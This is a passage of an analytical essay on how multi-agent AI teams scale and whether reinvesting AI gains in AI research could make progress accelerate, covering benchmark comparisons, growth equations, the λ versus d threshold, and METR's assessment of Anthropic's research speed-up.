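| Quantity | Exponent for specialists | Growth from one specialist to eight | Rough exponent for all agents |
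|---|---|---|---|
| Code, fixed tasks | 0.31 | ×1.9 | 0.43 |
| Code, all long tasks | 0.41 | ×2.3 | 0.57 |
| Code, open-ended tasks | 0.66 | ×3.9 | 0.91 |
| Archive reads | 1.13 | ×10.5 | 1.56 |

After the correction, output is nearly linear on open-ended tasks but still clearly sublinear on fixed tasks. The range of sizes is also much narrower than for cities, which run from small towns to tens of millions of people.

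Bettencourt assumes that a city's output is proportional to its interactions. In these organisations, interactions grew superlinearly but lines of code did not. Communication grew at about the same rate on both kinds of task, although the exponents for code were far apart. More contact therefore does not guarantee more output. However, lines of code are a poor measure of output, since a good program may be short and discussion may improve its quality.

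Coordination explains part of the shortfall. It took 12 per cent of working time in organisations that could hire one specialist and 30 per cent in those that could hire eight. Nine agents who spend 70 per cent of their time on the task do about 3.6 times as much direct work as two who spend 88 per cent on it. If coordination were the only cause of the shortfall, the exponent for all agents would be 0.85. The rest must have other causes, such as duplicated effort or tasks that need only a certain amount of code.

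### Team size and test scores

Scores on standard tests are a more direct measure of whether larger teams do better work. Zarov and colleagues compared teams of different sizes with two other ways of using computation. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the eight-specialist team. In the other, eight agents worked separately, and another copy of the model chose among their answers.

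| Test | Alone | Two specialists | Four | Eight | One agent, same tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

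Teams helped most with professional work and research reports, which divide easily into parts. Adding two specialists improved results on proofs a lot, but adding eight improved them less. On command-line tasks, results were worse with eight specialists than with none. In a simulated season of sports betting, the lone agent lost 4 per cent of its money and the team of eight specialists lost 23 per cent.

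Most of the benefit came from additional computation rather than teamwork. On the tests where the eight-specialist team beat the lone agent, a single agent with the same number of tokens as the team achieved about four fifths of the gain. The average score of the eight separate agents was within a point of the team's. The team's main advantage was speed. It finished about three times as fast as the single agent with equal tokens and nearly twice as fast as the separate agents. Following an experiment in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Zarov and colleagues also gave a team and a lone agent equal time for research before they wrote their reports. The team did worse than the lone agent with three minutes, when hiring and planning used up much of its time, and better with five, ten or twenty.

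Organisation also has to suit the agents. Zarov and colleagues put two other models, which had not trained in these organisations, into the same arrangement with eight specialists. Each model scored lower on 12 of 16 tests than it did alone, though this may be just because the models were unfamiliar with the tools.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, reached compatible conclusions from a broader comparison. They tested single agents and four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with models from three families, and gave all of them the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The agents in a team worked independently, under a central agent, directly with one another, or with both central and direct coordination. Returns to coordination diminished once a single agent did well enough on a task, so a better model gains less from teammates, at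 least on the same tasks. The overhead of teamwork hurt performance on tasks that required many tools, and errors spread more easily in teams without a central agent to check the work.

The largest group, MoltBook, has the weakest results. It is a social network for AI agents with over two million members, enough for about two trillion pairs. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) added their own agents to it, which looked like ordinary members and posted problems with known answers. The network did worse on hard questions than a single leading model. Even on simple tasks such as counting in sequence, most posts received no reply, and discussions rarely went beyond one response. When agents did respond to posts that required combining scattered information, they often combined it correctly. Pairs of agents add to output only if they interact, and hardly any on MoltBook did.

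### More minds or better minds

The value of additional minds matters for forecasts because AI models are easy to copy. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) name large groups of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, in ten years developers could run ten billion copies for every one they can run now.

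Yudkowsky ranks extra minds below larger, faster or better-designed ones. A popular illustration is a 1999 internet game in which Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat about 50,000 people in 62 moves. His opponents voted on each move with the help of several strong young players. If the typical voter had an Elo rating of 1,500 and playing strength were proportional to the number of players, the 50,000 together would have played at about 3,380, since each tenfold increase adds 400 points. Kasparov was rated about 2,850, so his expected score would have been only about 5 per cent. If strength had instead grown as the number of players to the power of 0.72, the two sides would have been equal.

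A single game is weak evidence, and this one tested only one way of combining minds, which was voting. A vote selects the most popular move, which may not come from the best analysis. Many voters followed the advisers, so far fewer than 50,000 people were thinking independently. Still, the crowd played much better than a typical member could have alone. The game shows that adding people is a poor substitute for skill when a task is hard to divide, but it doesn't establish a general exponent for how performance scales with the number of minds.

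Zarov and colleagues' experiments are a better test of speed against number of agents. A single agent with the same number of tokens came close to the eight-specialist team on average but took three times as long. If the model ran three times as fast, one copy would nearly match nine copies in the same time, which supports Yudkowsky's ranking. The team still led by 7 percentage points on a test of difficult web searches and by 4 on professional work, perhaps because each specialist can concentrate on its own part of the material. In principle one fast agent could play each role in turn, as one processor can imitate many, but just telling the single agent to keep working did not make it do this.

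Using more agents can make up for a weaker model, but only where the work divides well. On a set of hard software problems, Zarov and colleagues' model solved 28 per cent alone and at best 35 per cent in a team, while a stronger model, Inkling Small, solved 47 per cent alone. On professional work, the weaker model with eight specialists scored 37 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for Inkling Small alone.

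Copies of one model may also be less useful to one another than people are. In Arbesman and colleagues' model of cities, contacts between people from distant circles can be worth more than contacts between neighbours. Agents with the same parameters differ only in their instructions and what they have read, so they are likely to share many blind spots. Groups of different models might do better, but the exponents from *Avalon-M1* do not cover such groups.

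Experiments with nine agents also don't show what very large groups can do. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from a group with around 10,000 agents working at once. Calculating an exponent from that result would require knowing how far 100 or 1,000 of the same agents would have got in the same time.

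## What happens when gains are reinvested in research

The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations could instead have tried to make AI models cheaper to run. If they had succeeded, OpenAI could have afforded more agents for the next round of research, and still more for the round after that. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends less on the scaling exponent β than on how the rate of progress changes as progress accumulates.

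### Growth that feeds on itself

The simplest equation for such a loop is

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^*p*

In the equation d*I*/d*t* = *cIᵖ*, *I* is the level of ability, d*I*/d*t* is its rate of improvement, *c* is a constant, and *p* measures how strongly ability speeds up its own improvement. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If *p* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

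Take *p* = 1.5, with *c* = 1 and a starting ability of 1. Dividing both sides by *I*^1.5 and integrating gives 2(1 − *I*^−0.5) = *t*, so

*I* = 1/(1 − *t*/2)²

This becomes infinite at *t* = 2. The same starting point gives very different results at other values of *p*:

| Time | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
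| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a general formula for when ability becomes infinite. If ability *I* grows at a rate of at least *cI*^*p* and *p* is above one, it becomes infinite no later than time *I*(0)^(1−*p*)/(*c*(*p* − 1)), where *I*(0) is its starting level. If it grows no faster than *cI*^*p*, with *p* at most one and *c* bounded, it never becomes infinite. When *I*(0) and *c* are both 1 and *p* is 1.1, the formula gives a time of 10. Ability reaches 9.3 by *t* = 2, compared with 7.4 under exponential growth, so the two curves would be hard to distinguish from early data.

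This kind of growth is called hyperbolic. According to Genewein and colleagues, Ray Solomonoff was the first to discuss it for self-improving AI, in 1985. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before the date when it predicts infinity. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape well before then, but nobody knows at what level it will flatten.

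Superlinear returns to a resource are neither necessary nor sufficient for an explosion. Suppose ability *I* equals *R*^β, where *R* is the resource, and the resource grows at a rate of *I*^*q*. Then d*R*/d*t* = *R*^(β*q*), which explodes if β*q* exceeds one. If β = 0.5 and *q* = 3, returns are sublinear, but a resource that starts at 1 becomes infinite at *t* = 2. If β = 1.15 and *q* = 0.5, returns are superlinear, but growth is slower than exponential. In a version with several inputs, Jafari and colleagues find that an explosion requires the exponents for computing power and algorithmic efficiency to add up to more than one, so each can be well below one.

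The measuring scale also affects *p*, though less than it affects β. Squaring every score lowers *p* from 1.5 to 1.25, but the explosion still comes at *t* = 2. Raising every score to a power cannot move *p* across the threshold. Moving the scale's zero has a larger effect. Adding 10 to every score raises the measured exponent at *I* = 1 from 1.5 to 16.5. This complicates Jafari and colleagues' proposal to estimate *p* from benchmark records, because they set the zero of their ability index at a chosen reference date, and a different date would give a different *p*.

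### A threshold for accelerating research

Economists who study innovation use a model that separates two influences on progress. Applied to AI software, it is

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^−*d*

where *A* is software efficiency, the amount of work of a given quality that developers can get from a fixed stock of computers, and *R* is research effort. The exponent λ gives the returns to parallel effort. It is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work or lose time to coordination. The exponent *d* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *d* is 0.5, a fourfold gain in efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort will produce.

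Now suppose AI does all the research. Doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes *A*^(λ−*d*). This is the earlier equation with *p* = 1 + λ − *d*. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than *d*, whether or not λ is above one:

| λ | *d* | Growth rate after efficiency doubles | After a thousandfold gain | Result |
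|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | ×1.15 | ×4.0 | accelerates |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | unchanged | unchanged | exponential |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | ×0.87 | ×0.25 | slows down |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | ×0.81 | ×0.13 | slows down |

Research slows down in the last row despite nearly linear returns to effort, while it accelerates in the first row despite clearly sublinear returns. But the acceleration in the first row is less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests. If physical limits capped efficiency gains at a thousandfold, the pace of research there would never exceed four times its starting value.

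History can provide an estimate of the ratio λ/*d*. Suppose research effort has grown at a steady rate *n* and efficiency at a steady rate *g*. For the growth rate to stay constant, *R*^λ must rise exactly as fast as *A*^*d*, so λ*n* = *dg*, and

λ/*d* = *g*/*n*

Under these assumptions, the ratio exceeds one if efficiency has grown faster than the effort that produced it.

This test only works if *A* is measured on a fixed scale, because squaring *A* would double *g* and therefore the ratio. The feedback loop requires a scale on which doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers a given computer can run. Efficiency then measures how much extra hardware a software improvement is equivalent to, which does not depend on the choice of scale.

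### Experiments, hardware and limits

The model leaves out experiments. Researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and better software does not supply more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

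With a labour exponent of 0.55, ten times the labour speeds up progress 3.5-fold, and a tenfold speed-up requires ten times as much labour and ten times as many chips. If AI supplies unlimited labour but the stock of chips stays fixed, this exponent must exceed *d*.

Even this may be too optimistic, since the formula assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce computing power indefinitely. If waiting for experiments takes up half of a project's time and nothing can shorten the wait, infinitely fast researchers would only double the project's speed, as in Amdahl's law. However, more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need, and able researchers may learn as much from fewer experiments. A test at the scale of the largest models will still need more computing power as those models grow.

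Counting researchers also ignores their quality. Better software might produce cleverer AI researchers as well as cheaper ones. If effective research effort grew as *A*^*q*, with *q* above one, the condition for acceleration would become *q*λ > *d*. This would make an explosion more likely, whereas a shortage of chips has the opposite effect.

AI could also increase computing power by designing better chips or earning the money to buy them, but this feedback loop is slower than the software one because factories take years to build. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. The software model includes only the growth in algorithmic efficiency. If spending stopped growing, research would have to make up for the missing hardware before it could accelerate.

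Jafari and colleagues derive ceilings on growth from several physical constraints, including a data centre's power supply, its cooling, the speed at which chips exchange data with memory, and the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Some of these ceilings are much closer than others. A data centre could reach the limit of its power supply next year and get a larger supply later, but no engineering can remove the minimum energy for erasing a bit at a given temperature. These limits rule out infinite growth, but they don't determine how much growth would accelerate before reaching them.

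### How fast research gets harder

The best-known evidence on *d* comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it, adjusted for their pay, and called the result research productivity. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew at a steady 35 per cent or so a year from the early 1970s, but by 2014 sustaining that growth took about 18 times as much research effort as at the start. Research productivity had fallen by nearly 7 per cent a year. They found similar declines in farming and medicine, and for the American economy as a whole.

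Chip research has diminishing returns, as many people point out, but they fall well short of the threshold at which reinvestment would stop speeding up progress. Effort grew 18-fold while the number of transistors per chip grew more than a millionfold, so λ/*d* is about 5. If λ is one, as Bloom and colleagues assume, *d* is only about 0.2. For the whole economy, their data give a *d* of about 3, and so a ratio of about a third, because output per unit of inputs grew slowly while research effort grew fast. Under this model, progress would have sped up in a chip industry where transistors did the research, but not in an economy where productivity did the research.

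Neither case is a close guide to AI. Denser chips did not produce proportionally more chip designers, so no feedback loop justifies measuring *A* by transistor counts. The fall in research productivity is much better established than either ratio.

*Pushing the complexity barrier* (Gros, 2012) found much lower returns in two other fields. In weather forecasting, it measures success as the reciprocal of the forecast error. For Germany, this measure doubled about every ten years for one-day forecasts and about every 40 for seven-day forecasts, while computing power doubled every year and a half. Accuracy therefore scaled with computing power with an exponent of 0.15 (1.5/10) for one-day forecasts and 0.0375 (1.5/40) for seven-day ones. Halving the error takes about 100 times the computing power at one day and about 100 million times at seven. Gros concludes that the exponent drops towards zero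 as a task becomes more complex.

The highest national life expectancy for women rose by a steady 2.4 years per decade for more than a century and a half. Health spending grew roughly exponentially for at least the last half-century of that period, so Gros describes the returns as logarithmic. But people also spend on health to feel better, and the early gains came from hygiene that cost comparatively little. The forecasting exponents are more reliable, although forecasters also improved their models and collected more data over those decades, so computing power alone would have achieved even less.

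Gros infers from these cases that many small projects return more than a few large ones. When returns follow a concave curve that starts at zero, splitting a budget does increase the total return, but only if the projects' results add up. If twenty teams each make the same small improvement to a seven-day forecast, the forecast improves no more than if one team had made it.

The exponent of 0.15 for weather forecasting is not directly comparable with any threshold for acceleration, even though it looks far below one. Better forecasts do not supply more forecasters, and a research loop's progress would not be measured in forecast accuracy. Gros's results show how steep diminishing returns can be when the problem is inherently hard to predict. They do not show how closely improving AI software resembles forecasting a chaotic atmosphere, and software efficiency has so far improved much faster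 than forecasts have.

### Estimates for software

Estimates for software come mainly from the research groups Epoch AI and Forethought. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated λ/*d* for several kinds of program. Their central figures ran from about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish to more than 3 for programs that solve logic problems, with wide margins of error. A later Forethought analysis of a software explosion used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If probability is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that λ exceeds *d* is 58 per cent.

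Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. This is uncertain because the estimated range for returns to software research includes values above one, at which progress would accelerate, and values below one, at which it would slow.

Much of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as research effort. For illustration, suppose the number of AI researchers doubles every year and the computing power for their experiments quadruples. Genewein and colleagues give yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency of between threefold and sixfold. With Greenblatt's weights for labour and computing power, the ratio comes out as follows:

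| Research effort | Yearly growth in effort | Ratio if efficiency triples | Ratio if it grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | ×2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Staff and experiments | ×2.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Staff and experiments, but AI adds only staff | ×2.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The same history supports either acceleration or a slowdown. Counting only staff attributes all past progress to researchers and none to experiments, so it overstates what extra researchers would achieve. The last row is the most relevant if chips are scarce and AI provides only labour. None of the rows allows for AI researchers becoming cleverer, which would raise the ratio.

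### Chalmers, Chollet and Thorstad

Philosophers and AI researchers argued about the same threshold before anyone had estimated it. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument around a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If machines 10 per cent more intelligent than people can design machines 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, and so on, the series has no upper limit.

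Chalmers named diminishing returns as one way the thesis might fail. If a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5, with each gain half the one before, intelligence levels off only about 21 per cent above its starting point. The thesis might also fail if intelligence correlates poorly with the ability to design things, or has an upper limit.

The thesis describes growth per generation, so predicting growth over time requires an assumption about how long each generation takes. If each 10 per cent step takes a year, growth is exponential. If the time per step starts at one year and falls in inverse proportion to the designers' intelligence, infinitely many steps fit into 11 years. In the research model, steady exponential growth requires λ to equal *d*, and a rising growth rate requires λ to be larger than *d*. Chalmers gave no measurements that would show which condition holds.

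In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet expected bottlenecks to restrain self-improving AI, as he thought they had restrained science. In his view, science already improves itself, because its discoveries produce better instruments and methods. Yet he argued that exponentially growing effort has brought only linear progress, because each field gets harder and larger groups find it harder to communicate.

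The pattern Chollet describes does not settle the question, even if he is right about it. For every positive λ and *d* in the research model, exponential growth in effort leads to a constant growth rate of *A*, so the logarithm of *A* rises linearly. Transistor counts and the productivity of the whole economy both roughly follow this pattern, but the ratio of *A*'s growth rate to that of effort is about 5 for transistor counts and about a third for productivity. The answer depends on this ratio and on what would happen if discoveries supplied the effort. Discoveries in physics supply little of it, because they do not enlarge physicists' brains and rarely produce many new physicists.

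Chollet claimed that self-improving processes bring only linear progress. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that a graph of world economic output on almost any timescale refutes this. That is a fair reply to the general claim, because output has grown exponentially or faster for centuries. But the number of people grew too, so the graph doesn't show whether the returns to their effort were high.

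Yudkowsky's other example is the game of Go. Human players built up their knowledge over many generations, and no beginner working alone could match a professional. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, started from nothing and surpassed them all after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between this and human problem-solving more broadly, since civilisation also taught itself. The example does show that knowledge that took a society centuries to build need not take a machine as long. Go is a favourable case, however, because a program needs only computing power to play millions of games and learns at once who won. In the terms of the research model, each experiment costs almost nothing. Much of AI research has slower and more expensive experiments, and most medical research requires waiting to see what happens to patients.

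*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, makes a systematic case against the claim that self-improving machines will improve at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that Chalmers and others have not supplied it. He also gives reasons to expect the opposite: good ideas get harder to find, the parts of a process that do not speed up limit the whole, and physical resources are finite. He adds that exponential growth in hardware has brought only linear gains in performance in areas such as chess and Go.

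That last argument depends on the measuring scale, because a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. An explosion also does not need superlinear returns to hardware. Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find establishes only that *d* is above zero, but *d* can still be far smaller than λ, as it is for chips.

Objections based on bottlenecks and limits are harder to answer. The usual reply is that these determine where acceleration stops, and that a great deal of it can happen first. Genewein and colleagues take roughly this position, agreeing with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption but pointing out that nobody knows when the frictions will start to matter. A bottleneck can also prevent acceleration from starting, as the last row of the table for software illustrates. Thorstad's arguments are therefore strong against anyone who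 infers many orders of magnitude of growth from the feedback loop alone. They are much weaker against a forecast of a few years of research at several times the usual speed, which does not need growth to continue for long.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The first detailed outside measurement of such a speed-up came in November 2026, after METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their findings.

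Their public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

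Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

METR's staff guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this guess substantially uncertain. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They also thought other factors had influenced the speed-up in late 2025, when reasoning models may have been improving Anthropic's scores. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life".

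Tadepalli disputes the 80 per cent figure. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the computing power for training its final models that METR ruled out. Counting the extra experiments brings AI's share below half. The two estimates may differ partly because they assign credit differently. AI's help and the additional chips each made the other more useful, so no division of the credit is uniquely correct, as with brains and culture in human evolution.

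### What the speed-up implies about λ and *d*

Doubling the pace of overall progress requires research labour to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to provide all the extra growth in effective compute. In Genewein and colleagues' figures, training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. Progress at twice that pace means 144-fold growth a year (12 × 12), of which algorithms must supply 36-fold, so their growth rate must rise by a factor of 3.3. If efficiency originally grew sixfold a year, the factor is 2.8.

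Cotra uses a range of two to three. She assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important, so she squares this range to get a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. Ideas also become harder to find more quickly when progress is faster, so today's figure has to be higher, and she suggests about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimated that internal models sped them up about 12-fold.

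Her calculation assumes a value for the returns to labour, so it cannot measure them. The staff's estimate allows a rough check. If 12 times the labour made algorithms improve two to three times as fast, the exponent for labour is between ln 2/ln 12 and ln 3/ln 12, or 0.28 to 0.44. The true value would be somewhat higher because the problems got harder during the same months, but lower if extra experiments caused part of the speed-up. Either way, returns to labour appear clearly sublinear. The 12 is the least reliable of these numbers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the answers to an earlier staff survey did not correspond clearly to any particular kind of speed-up.

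The assessment gives even less information about *d*. Suppose software had been improving threefold a year, λ is 0.4, and research effort suddenly increases tenfold, then resumes its usual growth. Progress is 2.5 times as fast at first. A year later, it is still about 2.2 times as fast as before if *d* is 0.1, and 1.8 times if *d* is 0.3. METR's confidence interval easily contains both figures. In both cases λ exceeds *d*, but the speed-up fades because the extra effort was added once and did not keep growing with efficiency.

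Cotra argues that the speedup will keep growing. As models improve, they speed up researchers further, and she calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if returns to labour stay above *d* after the easier ideas are gone, or if the supply of chips grows fast enough to compensate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding, from people who saw the internal data, is some evidence against a high *d* or an imminent shortage of experiments.

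Outsiders cannot check whether λ is above or below *d*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's changes in pretraining loss don't settle it, because neither company has published the research effort behind them. A one-time change in pace could occur in either case. Outsiders would need to know whether the pace keeps rising as AI's contribution grows, and they would need yearly figures for algorithmic efficiency, labour and experimental computing power. METR's staff saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details of bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted both.
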